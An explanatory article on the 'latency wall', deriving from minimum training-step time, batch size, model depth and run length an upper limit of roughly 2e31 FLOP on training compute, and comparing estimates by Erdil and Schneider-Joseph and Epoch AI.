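# The latency wall: how the minimum time of a training step limits training compute

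## What happens in one training step and what has to happen in order

The latency wall is a proposed upper limit on how much computation can go into training an AI model within a fixed time. A large language model learns from text in a long series of training steps. In each step, a portion of the text passes through the model's layers one after another. Adding chips speeds up the arithmetic inside a layer but does little to reduce the short delays in starting a calculation on a chip or getting a message to another chip. Once those delays make up most of a step, adding more chips no longer helps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) worked out where this happens in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account from Epoch AI, the research organisation where Erdil worked, puts the limit at about 2e31 FLOP for a three-month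 run. FLOP are floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications, and 2e31 is a 2 followed by 31 zeros. The largest run known at the time had used about 5e25 FLOP.

The argument depends on which parts of training have to happen in order, which is easiest to see by following one batch of text through one step.

### One batch, from tokens to update

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A batch is the set of tokens that the model processes in one step, and the batch size is the number of tokens in it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained the model Chinchilla for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its batch size was 1.5 million tokens at first and 3 million from the middle of the run.

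Each token becomes a list of numbers (8,192 in Chinchilla) that goes through the layers of a transformer, the design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. The original transformer had stacks of six layers; Chinchilla has 80. A layer has two main parts. Attention mixes information from other tokens in the same passage into each token's numbers, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's numbers separately. A layer's output numbers are called its activations, and they are the input to the next layer.

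Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication. A layer's parameters (its weights) are stored in large tables of numbers, and the chips multiply each of these by another table with one column per token. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token at every position in the text. The forward pass ends with computing the loss, a single number that is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

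In the backward pass, the chips calculate a gradient for every weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight moved a little. This calculation starts at the loss and works back through the layers to the first, because an early weight affects the loss only through the layers after it. An optimizer then uses the gradients to shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This update ends the step, and the next batch goes through the updated model.

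The compute of a whole run follows from these pieces. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the cost is 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, since every matrix multiplication on the way up leads to two on the way down. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore put training compute at

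C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (batch size times number of steps). Chinchilla saw 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9e23 FLOP.

The formula leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with each other. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts that part at T/8D of the rest, where T is the length of the passage in tokens and D here is the length of each token's list of numbers. For a model as wide as Chinchilla and a passage of 8,192 tokens, the ratio is an eighth. That is small enough to ignore in an argument about orders of magnitude, but for very long passages it would be too large to ignore.

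### Work that can go on side by side

Each entry in the product of two matrices depends only on one row of the first matrix and one column of the second, so a thousand chips can each calculate a different block of the product at the same time.

The tokens of a batch are also nearly independent. A finished model has to write one token before it can start on the next, but in training the text already exists, so the model predicts the next token at all positions at once. A mask in the attention part blocks information from later positions. Tokens in the same passage do affect each other through attention, but within a layer the chips can process them all at the same time. Separate passages don't affect each other until the chips add up their gradients.

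In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small routing calculation sends each token to one or a few of them. The experts can process different tokens at the same time, which adds another kind of parallelism. Each token uses only some of the model's parameters, so N in the formula above counts only those.

All of this affects where the arithmetic takes place. How To Scale Your Model's *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them* points out that training on ten thousand chips is, in the abstract, the same computation as training on one.

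### Work that has to wait

*Pipelined Training with Stale Weights of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) lists the dependencies that remain for neural networks in general. A layer cannot start until the layer below has delivered its activations. The backward pass cannot start until the forward pass has produced the loss. The next batch cannot enter until the update has changed the weights, because a gradient describes the slope of the loss only at the current weights. Larger batches reduce the number of updates, but beyond the critical batch size they save few further steps.

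Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify each layer to two matrix multiplications that must run in sequence, reasoning that the ones attention needs can run alongside them. A model with L layers then needs 2L sequential multiplications in the forward pass and 2L in the backward pass, which makes 320 per step for Chinchilla's 80 layers. At 1.5 to 3 million tokens per batch, training on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 470,000 to 930,000 steps. The entire run therefore contains 150 to 300 million matrix multiplications that must happen one after another, however many chips are used.

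The count for the backward pass may look too low. It has twice the arithmetic of the forward pass and yet adds only the same number of links to the chain. The reason lies in what the two backward multiplications are for. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by its weights W to get Y = WX, and the backward pass has just delivered G, the gradient of the loss with respect to Y. As *OptPipe* (2025) sets out, the chips now calculate two things:

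- the activation gradient, WᵀG, which describes how the loss depends on the input X;
- the weight gradient, GXᵀ, which describes how the loss depends on the weights W.

The input X was the output of the layer below, so that layer needs WᵀG to begin its backward calculation. Only the optimizer needs GXᵀ, at the end of the step, so until then the chips can calculate it whenever they would otherwise be idle.

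*Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) turned this observation into a working method. Standard software computed both gradients in one backward function, which made lower layers wait for weight gradients they did not need. The new method computed the two separately and filled gaps in the schedule with the weight-gradient calculations. On models of 1.5 to 28.3 billion parameters and up to 32 chips, it processed up to 23% more text per second with similar memory, and up to 31% more with extra memory. The loss after every step matched that of the ordinary schedule bit for bit, so delaying the weight gradients did not change what the model learned.

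### Splitting the work over many chips

Engineers can divide a training run in four ways. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. Tensor parallelism cuts the weight matrices into blocks and gives each chip one block. Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different chips, which pass activations from one to the next. Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips.

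Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that there are only four ways to divide training between chips. A single matrix multiplication can be split only along the batch (data parallelism) or along the dimensions of the weights (tensor parallelism). Any further division has to assign whole multiplications to different chips, either by layer (pipeline parallelism) or by expert (expert parallelism). They count splitting a long passage between chips as a variant of data parallelism. Large runs combine several methods. According to Epoch AI, the language model Falcon-180B was trained on 4,096 chips with 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism.

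In pipeline parallelism, all the layers can be busy at once because they work on different tokens, but each token still has to go through the layers in order. If a whole batch went through eight groups of chips in one piece, seven groups would be idle at any moment. Engineers therefore cut the batch into microbatches that follow each other through the pipeline. This keeps the chips busy, but each microbatch still takes just as long to get from the first layer to the last.

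Chips that share work also have to combine their results, mostly through an all-reduce, in which a group of chips add up their partial results and each receives the total. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* explains that data parallelism needs no communication in the forward pass and uses an all-reduce to sum the chips' gradients before the update. Tensor parallelism requires much more frequent communication, with an all-reduce after every one or two matrix multiplications, because each chip often has only part of the sum that makes up an activation. These all-reduces lie directly on the serial chain, and a deep model goes through hundreds of them in every step.

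### Latency and bandwidth

The time an exchange takes depends on the connection's bandwidth, which is the amount of data it can move per second, and its latency, which is the delay that remains even when there is almost nothing to send. On a link with a bandwidth of 100 gigabytes per second and a latency of 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), one gigabyte takes 10 milliseconds to cross, and latency adds a thousandth to that. Ten kilobytes take a tenth of a microsecond plus the same 10 microseconds, so nearly all the time is latency. Jia's *Automated Approaches to Accelerate Machine Learning* makes the same point about all-reduces and similar exchanges, and adds that latency rises with the number of participants.

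Calculations have latency too. *how fast can we perform a forward pass* gives the example of 1,000 forward passes that run in parallel and take one second each. The throughput is 1,000 passes per second, but the latency of a forward pass is still one second. A computation that needs the result of one pass before starting the next has to wait the full second each time.

The difference matters because a developer can buy more total bandwidth by adding chips and cables, which speeds up the run, though inefficiently. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that when bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilization (the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that the run achieves) typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Under the cube-root rule, using eight times as many chips would halve utilization but still do four times as much work per second. When latency is the bottleneck,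 utilization is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so eight times as many chips do the same amount of work per second.

### Amdahl's law and the growth of the serial part

Computer engineers have argued about limits of this kind since the 1960s. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in typical computing jobs went on managing data, work that seemed to be inherently sequential. Even if special-purpose machines could halve that share, he reasoned, parallel processors would raise throughput at most five to seven times. Amdahl wrote no equation. The usual modern form is

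speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/m),

where s is the share of the work that is serial and m the number of machines. If 1% of a job is serial, 100 machines make it about 50 times faster, 1,000 machines 91 times, and a million machines 99.99 times. No number of machines gives more than a 100-fold speed-up, because the serial 1% still takes as long as it ever did.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with a bigger computer usually run a bigger job in the same time rather than the same job faster. In Gustafson's experience, nearly all the extra work was parallel, and the serial part did not grow. On problems that grew with the machine, Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 from 1,024 processors.

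Half of this fits AI training well. Developers keep the duration roughly constant (Epoch AI notes that runs rarely exceed six months, since hardware and methods go out of date) and use additional chips to train larger models. But the serial part of training grows as well, because of the Chinchilla rule. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how best to divide a given amount of compute between parameters and tokens. They found that both should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every benchmark.

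The ratio of tokens to parameters stays near 20 because of how the loss depends on each. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the loss as a constant plus A/N^α plus B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For the best split of a fixed budget, D/N changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). The two exponents are approximately equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) stresses, so this power is close to zero. It may not be exactly zero, because in two of the three methods in the 2022 study the best number of tokens grew slightly faster than the number of parameters. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many developers also deliberately go well above 20 to get a smaller model that is cheap to run. For the same compute and batch size, that means more steps.

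Under the rule, a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the tokens and a hundred times the compute. It also needs ten times as many steps unless the batch grows, and each step usually involves more layers. If Chinchilla's run had been spread over three months, each step could have taken 8 to 17 seconds. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model of 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens. With batches of 3 million tokens, that is 72 million steps, so finishing in three months would leave about 0.11 seconds for each. In that time, the tokens must go forward through all the layers and the gradients must come back. If a step has a minimum duration that no number of chips can shorten, that minimum limits how large a training run can be and still finish on time.

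## How a minimum step time becomes a ceiling of about 2e31 FLOP

A training run lasts at least as long as its number of steps multiplied by the minimum time per step. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* describes the latency wall in this general form. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used the batch size, the number of layers, the time for one matrix multiplication and the length of the run to calculate the largest model that can finish training on time.

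### The shortest possible step

Let t_L be the shortest time in which a cluster can carry out one matrix multiplication and get the result to the chips that need it next. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set it at 9 microseconds, which allows for delays both inside a chip and in the network. A model with L layers has 2L multiplications in sequence on the way forward and 2L on the way back, so a step takes at least

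4 × L × t_L.

For 100 layers this comes to 3.6 milliseconds.

Real steps take far longer, because each chip has a lot of arithmetic to do. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that in the large runs of 2024, a single multiplication typically kept a chip busy for 1 to 10 milliseconds, so a delay of 9 microseconds made almost no difference. To get a step down to 3.6 milliseconds, a developer would have to send the whole batch through the layers in one piece and spread every multiplication across so many chips that each chip's share takes no longer than the delay.

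The developer can't keep the network out of t_L by using data parallelism alone, because each chip's computation would take too long. Data parallelism needs no communication in the forward pass, but it gives every chip complete weight matrices. In the largest model that could be trained in three months (worked out below), each matrix would have about 2.2 trillion entries. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2024, can do roughly 5e14 multiply-accumulates per second at 16-bit precision, so it would take 4.4 milliseconds to process one token through one matrix, which is longer than the whole step.

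So the chips have to divide each matrix between them and exchange partial results. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* that this exchange depends on the output of the previous multiplication, whereas chips can fetch stored weights ahead of time. The network delay is therefore part of the work that has to happen in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph include this delay because a model of this size would not fit in one chip's memory.

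### How many steps fit in three months

With 20 tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens. At b tokens per batch that takes 20N/b steps. Multiplying by the minimum step time gives the shortest possible run:

(20N / b) × 4 × L × t_L = 80 × N × L × t_L / b.

If this has to equal the available time, t_train, the largest possible model has

N = (b / L) × t_train / (80 × t_L)

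parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, 9 microseconds and three months. The calculation is easy to follow from the step time upwards:

- Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, which leaves room for 2.2 billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds.
- At 4 million tokens each, those steps process about 8.8e15 tokens.
- A twentieth of that is about 440 trillion parameters.
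- Training compute is 6 × N × D, or 6 × 4.4e14 × 8.8e15, which is about 2.3e31 FLOP.

Chinchilla's run had fewer than a million steps, so this one would have over 2,000 times as many. Epoch AI did the same calculation with 120 layers, which lowers the result to about 365 trillion parameters and 1.6e31 FLOP. Both results round to 400 trillion parameters and 2e31 FLOP.

A 440-trillion-parameter model would probably have more than 100 layers, and its developer would probably use more than 4 million tokens per batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph keep both numbers fixed because the formula depends only on the ratio of batch size to layer count, b/L, and they expect the two to grow at similar rates.

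Their equation for compute looks different from the sum above because they count in multiply-accumulates, or MAC. One MAC is a multiplication followed by an addition, so it is worth two FLOP. Training then costs 3 MAC per parameter per token instead of 6 FLOP, and 20N tokens cost 60N² MAC. Putting in the formula for N gives

T = (3/320) × (b/L × t_train/t_L)² MAC.

With the same values, this is 1.15e31 MAC, or 2.3e31 FLOP. The paper's abstract rounds the limit to a power of ten, about 1e31 FLOP, which is close to the MAC figure only by coincidence.

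The full equation also divides by E, the sparsity factor of a mixture-of-experts model (total parameters divided by the parameters each token uses). Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that such a model needs 20 tokens for each of its total parameters. The largest N is then unchanged, but each token uses only N/E parameters, so the run takes less arithmetic. With E = 8, the ceiling would be 2.9e30 FLOP. Their simulations assume that the batch size grows with the square root of E, which would exactly cancel this reduction. Both the token ratio and the batch growth are uncertain, since Hoffmann and colleagues derived the Chinchilla rule from dense models, in which every token uses every parameter.

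### A cap on tokens before it is a cap on compute

The Chinchilla rule enters the calculation late. Before it does, the minimum step time has already fixed how many tokens a run can process:

D = b × t_train / (4 × L × t_L).

N does not appear here. If a developer makes a model wider without making it deeper, the chain of multiplications stays the same length, and with enough extra chips the minimum step time stays the same too. The latency wall therefore directly limits the number of tokens, to about 8.8e15. It limits compute only if a rule ties the number of parameters to the number of tokens. With r tokens per parameter, the compute ceiling is 6 × D²/r.

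A developer could get past 2e31 FLOP by choosing a smaller r. At 5 tokens per parameter, the same 8.8e15 tokens would train a model of 1.8 quadrillion parameters with 9.2e31 FLOP. Epoch AI mentions this option but does not consider it plausible, because an undertrained model gains less capability from the same compute. In the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, adding parameters would shrink the term that depends on N but leave the term that depends on D unchanged.

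Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run train it on more tokens per parameter. At 200 tokens per parameter, the ceiling falls to 2.3e30 FLOP.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Min trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on the same text many times over, then extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens. The best extrapolated result would take about 214 passes through the data in batches of 6.3 million tokens, or 340 million steps. On 6,144 H100s, at an assumed 2.1 seconds per step, the run would last 22.6 years. Min treats these numbers as an illustration because they are far beyond anything measured.

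With Chinchilla's 80 layers and a t_L of 9 microseconds, the same steps could in theory finish in 11 days, so the latency floor doesn't explain why that run takes so long. But 11 days is already an eighth of a three-month run, and the steps use only about 9e26 FLOP in total, less than a twenty-thousandth of the ceiling for a Chinchilla-style model. A run that repeats its data this often would run out of available steps at far less compute than that ceiling.

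A developer may also run out of text before it reaches the limit on training steps. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens without duplicates, and the cap of 8.8 quadrillion tokens is more than 17 times that. When it includes images, video and audio and allows for repeated passes over the data, it estimates a supply of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens by 2030. The cap lies inside that range, so it isn't clear which limit a developer would reach first. Text written by AI models could add to the supply, but generating it takes compute.

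### Why every error counts twice

Suppose t_L turns out to be 3 microseconds instead of 9. Three times as many steps fit into the run, so the model can see three times as many tokens. The Chinchilla rule then allows three times as many parameters. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it rises ninefold. The same happens with any quantity that changes the number of tokens:

| Assumption changed | Tokens | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) |
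|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8e15 | 4.4e14 | 2.3e31 |
| Batch of 12 million tokens instead of 4 million | 2.6e16 | 1.3e15 | 2.1e32 |
| 300 layers instead of 100 | 2.9e15 | 1.5e14 | 2.6e30 |
| t_L of 27 microseconds instead of 9 | 2.9e15 | 1.5e14 | 2.6e30 |
| Nine months instead of three | 2.6e16 | 1.3e15 | 2.1e32 |
| 60 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | 8.8e15 | 1.5e14 | 7.7e30 |

The last row differs because the number of tokens per parameter does not affect how many tokens fit in the training run, so a threefold error in that number changes the ceiling only threefold.

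Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give another example of the square at work. The schedule behind the 2e31 figure gets each batch through the model as fast as possible and accepts that many chips will stand idle. A schedule that keeps the chips busy with a stream of small microbatches needs a step three times as long. The largest run that latency allows at good utilization is therefore nine times smaller, at about 3e30 FLOP. (Shortages of bandwidth reduce utilization much earlier, from around 2e28 FLOP.)

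They describe the 3e30 figure as good to within one or two orders of magnitude. That margin seems about right for the ceiling too, since it contains the same square. If the batch size, the depth and t_L were each independently uncertain by a factor of three, the ceiling would typically be uncertain by a factor of about 45. Two threefold errors that pushed the ceiling in the same direction would move it 81-fold.

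The length of the run is more a choice than an estimate, but it matters just as much. Epoch AI expects future runs to last between two and nine months. Changing only the run length within that range moves the ceiling from 1e31 to 2.1e32 FLOP.

### Why more chips do not help

Each step of a run at the ceiling takes about 1e22 FLOP. To do that in 3.6 milliseconds, a cluster would need nearly 3 billion H100s working at their peak rate. Epoch AI's median projection is that one developer could devote the equivalent of about 100 million H100s to training in 2030.

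Suppose a developer had the 3 billion chips and bought 3 billion more. Each chip would have half as much arithmetic to do, finish it early and then wait through the same delays. The step would still take 3.6 milliseconds, and the run would still take three months. The cluster would do the same work in the same time with twice the chips, so its utilization would halve.

A bandwidth shortage is less severe because new chips add connections, so total throughput still grows. The extra chips could also process a larger batch, but this raises the latency ceiling only as long as larger batches reduce the number of steps.

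Current clusters are far from the point where adding chips stops helping. Fan and colleagues leave latency out of their formula for communication time because it is small for the amounts of data chips typically exchange in training. With their software, a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters reached 13.0 exaFLOP per second (an exaFLOP is 1e18 FLOP) on 12,288 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Three months at that rate is about 1e26 FLOP, so the calculated ceiling is more than 200,000 times higher.

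In Min's simulation of a cluster of H100s, dividing the 70-billion-parameter model over eight times as many chips made training 3.75 times faster, which would shorten a 22.6-year run to about six years. Dividing the model further brought no additional speed.

### What the calculation leaves out

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify in several places, and nearly always in the direction that makes the ceiling too high.

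The ceiling of about 2e31 FLOP is calculated for chips that never fail and always work at a constant speed. In a real cluster, every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and a failure can stop the run until engineers restore it. *TRANSIT* (2026), a paper on training with fewer machines, points out that larger clusters are more exposed to failures and lose more time recovering from them. Because maximum compute grows with the square of training time, a run that loses 10% of its time to failures loses 19% of its maximum compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think failures would be a serious but probably manageable problem in clusters of a million chips or more, but the ceiling involves billions of chips.

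They also leave out attention scoring, the part of a layer that compares tokens with each other. Scoring adds arithmetic and data movement, especially for long passages, and can lengthen the serial chain. Their count of two multiplications per layer assumes that attention runs alongside the feed-forward network, but in a standard transformer the feed-forward network waits for attention to finish. Epoch AI counts four sequential multiplications per layer, which would double the minimum step time and cut the ceiling to a quarter.

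For mixture-of-experts models, they assume that routing sends the same number of tokens to every expert. If one expert receives more than its share, the chips that hold it take longer, and the next layer can't start until they finish. The assumption therefore makes the calculated limit too high for these models, but it doesn't affect the 2e31 figure, which is for a dense model.

The remaining omissions matter less. At the end of a step, the chips add up their gradients, which adds about two network delays to a chain of 400 multiplications. The first and last stages of the model, which turn tokens into numbers and numbers into predictions, add a few multiplications per step. Treating the network delay as constant could be a larger problem, because with Nvidia's standard software the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of machines, according to Epoch AI.

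Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore regard their results as an upper limit on what real clusters will achieve. This limit holds only for a given batch size, depth and t_L, and errors in those values could raise or lower it. Such errors can also have a much larger effect than the omissions. Counting four multiplications per layer instead of two lowers the ceiling by a factor of four, while a batch ten times larger would raise it by a factor of a hundred.

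## How far the ceiling moves when the assumptions change

Three months before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published their paper, Epoch AI estimated the same limit in its August 2024 report on whether AI training can keep growing until 2030. It assumed a batch 15 times as large as theirs, a run three times as long and a model with about nine times as many layers, and got 6e31 FLOP, less than three times their estimate. The two estimates are close mostly because the differences in their inputs cancel out. With other inputs that the same researchers consider, the ceiling ranges from about 5e29 to more than 1e36 FLOP.

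### Epoch AI's estimate of August 2024

Epoch AI starts from a nine-month training run and a batch of 60 million tokens, the rumoured batch size of OpenAI's GPT-4. It counts four sequential multiplications per layer instead of two. Each takes 13.7 microseconds, with 4.5 for the multiplication itself and 9.2 for chips in the same server to exchange results. The forward and backward passes through a layer require eight multiplications in total, which take about 110 microseconds. Epoch AI rounds this up to 120.

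Larger models usually have more layers, so Epoch AI lets the depth grow with the number of parameters N. It uses a curve that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted to the models in the Chinchilla study:

L = 0.088 × N^0.27.

The curve gives 75 layers for Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, close to the actual 80. A model with ten times the parameters has just under twice as many layers.

With this depth and a minimum time per layer of t_layer, the largest model that can finish on time follows from

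N^1.27 = b × t_train / (20 × 0.088 × t_layer).

The largest model has about 700 trillion parameters and 900 layers, and training it takes 6e31 FLOP.

This version assumes that chips exchange results only within a server, which is unrealistic for a model of that size. Epoch AI therefore repeats the calculation for a cluster of 300 million H100s that splits each matrix over 2,000 chips. Exchanges between servers raise the delay to about 50 microseconds per multiplication and 400 microseconds per layer. The ceiling drops to 7e30 FLOP, or a model with about 240 trillion parameters. It would drop further if the smaller model did not also have fewer layers.

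Epoch AI also gives ranges, which it intends as 80% confidence intervals. With the batch fixed at 60 million tokens, the ceiling lies between 2e30 and 2e32 FLOP. If the batch grows with the cube root of model size, the range is 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP, which is the range given in the report's summary. The similarity of the two ranges is surprising because Epoch AI says such batch growth would push the wall back by about a factor of ten.

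The appendix that describes the model behind the ranges counts four delays per layer, while the main text counts eight. With a fixed batch, halving the delay raises the ceiling about threefold, which is small compared with ranges that span a factor of 30 to 100.

### Why the two results nearly agree

Compute goes with the square of the number of tokens that fit into a run, so the two estimates are easy to compare input by input:

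| Input | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Epoch AI, August 2024 | Effect on tokens | Effect on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 4 million | 60 million | × 15 | × 225 |
| Length of run | 3 months | 9 months | × 3 | × 9 |
| Layers | 100 | about 900 | ÷ 9 | ÷ 81 |
| Minimum time per layer | 36 microseconds | 120 microseconds | ÷ 3.3 | ÷ 11 |
| All four | | | × 1.5 | × 2.3 |

The larger batch and longer run raise the ceiling about 2,000-fold, but the extra layers and slower passage through each layer lower it about 900-fold. Together, these changes raise the ceiling by a factor of a little over two, or about 2.6 with Epoch AI's rounding.

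Part of this cancellation has a reason. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph keep both batch and depth near the values of existing models, while Epoch AI raises both, so the ratio of batch to depth, which is what matters, hardly changes, at 40,000 tokens per layer in one case and 67,000 in the other. The rest is coincidence, since a run three times as long has no connection to a layer that takes 3.3 times as long.

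The estimates are also not independent, because Epoch AI takes both the chip delay and the depth curve from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. If they are wrong about how depth grows, Epoch AI's ceiling will be wrong too. With 100 layers instead of 900, it would be about 5e33 FLOP.

### When batch and depth grow at different rates

In an appendix, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph drop the assumption that batch and depth grow at similar rates. Suppose the usable batch grows as some power of training compute and the number of layers as another, and let a be the batch exponent minus the depth exponent.

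The calculation starts from a reference run of 3e23 FLOP, about half the size of Chinchilla's, with 4 million tokens per batch and 100 layers. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of this size trains 50 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, which takes 250,000 steps. At 3.6 milliseconds per step, it could finish in 15 minutes. Three months is therefore enough time for a chain of multiplications about 8,800 times as long.

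How much compute fits into that room depends on how quickly the chain lengthens. The number of tokens grows with the square root of compute. More layers lengthen the chain further, and larger batches shorten it, so its length is proportional to

C^(1/2 − a),

where C is training compute. If a is zero, a chain 8,800 times as long allows 8,800² times the compute, or 77 million times. That gives the familiar 2.3e31 FLOP. For any other a, the growth factor is 77 million to the power 1/(1 − 2a):

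ceiling = 3e23 × (7.7e7)^(1/(1 − 2a)) FLOP.

With a = 0.2, the exponent is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the ceiling is about 4e36. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give 3e36, and the difference could come from rounding. The table gives the ceiling for intermediate values of a, assuming throughout that the number of layers grows as N^0.27, which is compute to the power 0.135.

| How the batch grows | a | Ceiling (FLOP) |
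|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4 million tokens | −0.135 | 5e29 |
| At the same rate as the depth | 0 | 2e31 |
| With the cube root of model size | 0.03 | 7e31 |
| With the number of tokens to the power 0.47 | 0.1 | 2e33 |
| With compute to the power 0.33 | about 0.2 | 3e36 to 4e36 |

At a = 0.5 the formula breaks down because the ceiling disappears. The batch would then grow so fast that a larger run would not need a longer chain than a small one.

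Each of the three growth laws at the bottom of the table has some support. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use cube-root growth in their main simulations, and Epoch AI's shorter account of their work gives the same 7e31 FLOP for it. Cube-root growth comes from a theory that links the critical batch size to gradient noise, but Merrill, Arora and colleagues object in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) that gradient noise can stand in for the critical batch size only under strong assumptions. The power of 0.47 comes from experiments in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024). The power of 0.33 comes from DeepSeek, which trained many of its models on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

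The last row is best read as showing that latency would stop mattering, because nobody could carry out such a run. It would need batches of about 70 billion tokens and some 3 quintillion tokens in total, around 150 times the top of Epoch AI's estimate of the data available by 2030. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that it would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. The row also relies on extrapolating a law measured on small models to 13 orders of magnitude beyond the reference run.

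If the useful batch stopped growing at 4 million tokens while models kept getting deeper (top row), the wall would be at 5e29 FLOP, only a few times larger than the runs Epoch AI expects in 2030.

A larger exponent a, which means batches can grow more quickly, also makes the ceiling more uncertain because it magnifies other errors. A threefold error in the delay moves the ceiling ninefold when a is zero, but almost 40-fold when a is 0.2.

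### Fewer or more tokens per parameter

For any number of tokens per parameter r, the ceiling is

C = (3 / (8r)) × (b × t_train / (L × t_L))² FLOP.

A smaller r raises it, but Epoch AI rejects undertraining because the same compute then buys less capability.

A developer who could train on more tokens would have good reason to do so instead of widening the model. At the latency wall, however, nobody can use more tokens, so a larger run requires a wider model. For moderate increases in compute, this works rather well. If the terms for parameters and tokens in the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues shrink with the same exponent, they are equally large at the best split. With an exponent of 0.35, close to the value Epoch AI uses, quadrupling compute from that split would lower the reducible loss (the part above the formula's constant) by 22% if parameters and tokens each doubled, and by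 19% if only parameters increased.

The gap widens with scale. A hundredfold increase in compute would cut the reducible loss by 55% if balanced between parameters and tokens, and by 40% if it all went into parameters. Widening the model alone could never cut the reducible loss by more than half, because the term for tokens would not change.

In its August report, Epoch AI tried optimizing the loss under a latency limit by undertraining, but found only small improvements and dropped the idea. This is consistent with the percentages above, since a model of this size would have very little reducible loss left. A developer with enough chips might still pay for a small improvement, but using four times the compute in the same three months would take about 12 billion H100s at peak rate instead of 3 billion.

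Models are more likely to be overtrained than undertrained. Going from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter cuts the ceiling to a tenth only if batch size and depth stay the same, and they probably would not. A model with fewer parameters usually also has fewer layers, so using the depth curve above, the ceiling falls by a factor of about four instead of ten.

Batch size may further soften the effect of overtraining. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* found that the critical batch size grew with the amount of data but barely changed when only the model grew. An overtrained model could then use nearly the same batch as a larger model trained on the same number of tokens. If the batch grows as the 0.47 power of tokens, tenfold overtraining only halves the ceiling. By the same finding, widening a model without adding data would not make larger batches useful, so undertraining would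 not raise the cap on tokens.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, a mixture-of-experts model with sparsity factor E has a ceiling E times lower than a dense model's. When E is 64, the ceiling falls from 2.3e31 to 3.6e29 FLOP.

If the batch grows with the square root of E, it increases eightfold, to 32 million tokens. The run can then process eight times as many tokens, and the Chinchilla rule allows eight times as many parameters, so their product rises 64-fold. Each token still uses only a 64th of the parameters, so the compute returns to 2.3e31 FLOP. If the batch could grow faster than the square root of E, sparse models would have a higher ceiling than dense ones.

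Erdil and Schneider-Joseph chose the square root without direct evidence, and they ask for experiments on it. They also ask whether the best amount of data scales with the total number of parameters, as they assume. If it scales instead with the number of parameters active for each token, the run could process the same 8.8e15 tokens with 440 trillion active parameters, and the ceiling would be 2.3e31 FLOP at any sparsity. Epoch AI left sparsity out of its latency estimate because the scaling of sparse models is poorly understood.

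### Earlier and later work

Jacob Steinhardt did a closely related calculation in the 2022 blog post *how fast can we perform a forward pass*. Steinhardt wanted to know how fast future AI systems could work, for instance on research, and did not calculate a limit on training. He treats a model as a chain of matrix multiplications, about two per layer, and notes that the model's width doesn't affect the time. On Nvidia's A100 chips each multiplication would take 4 to 5 microseconds, so Chinchilla's 160 would take about 0.7 milliseconds.

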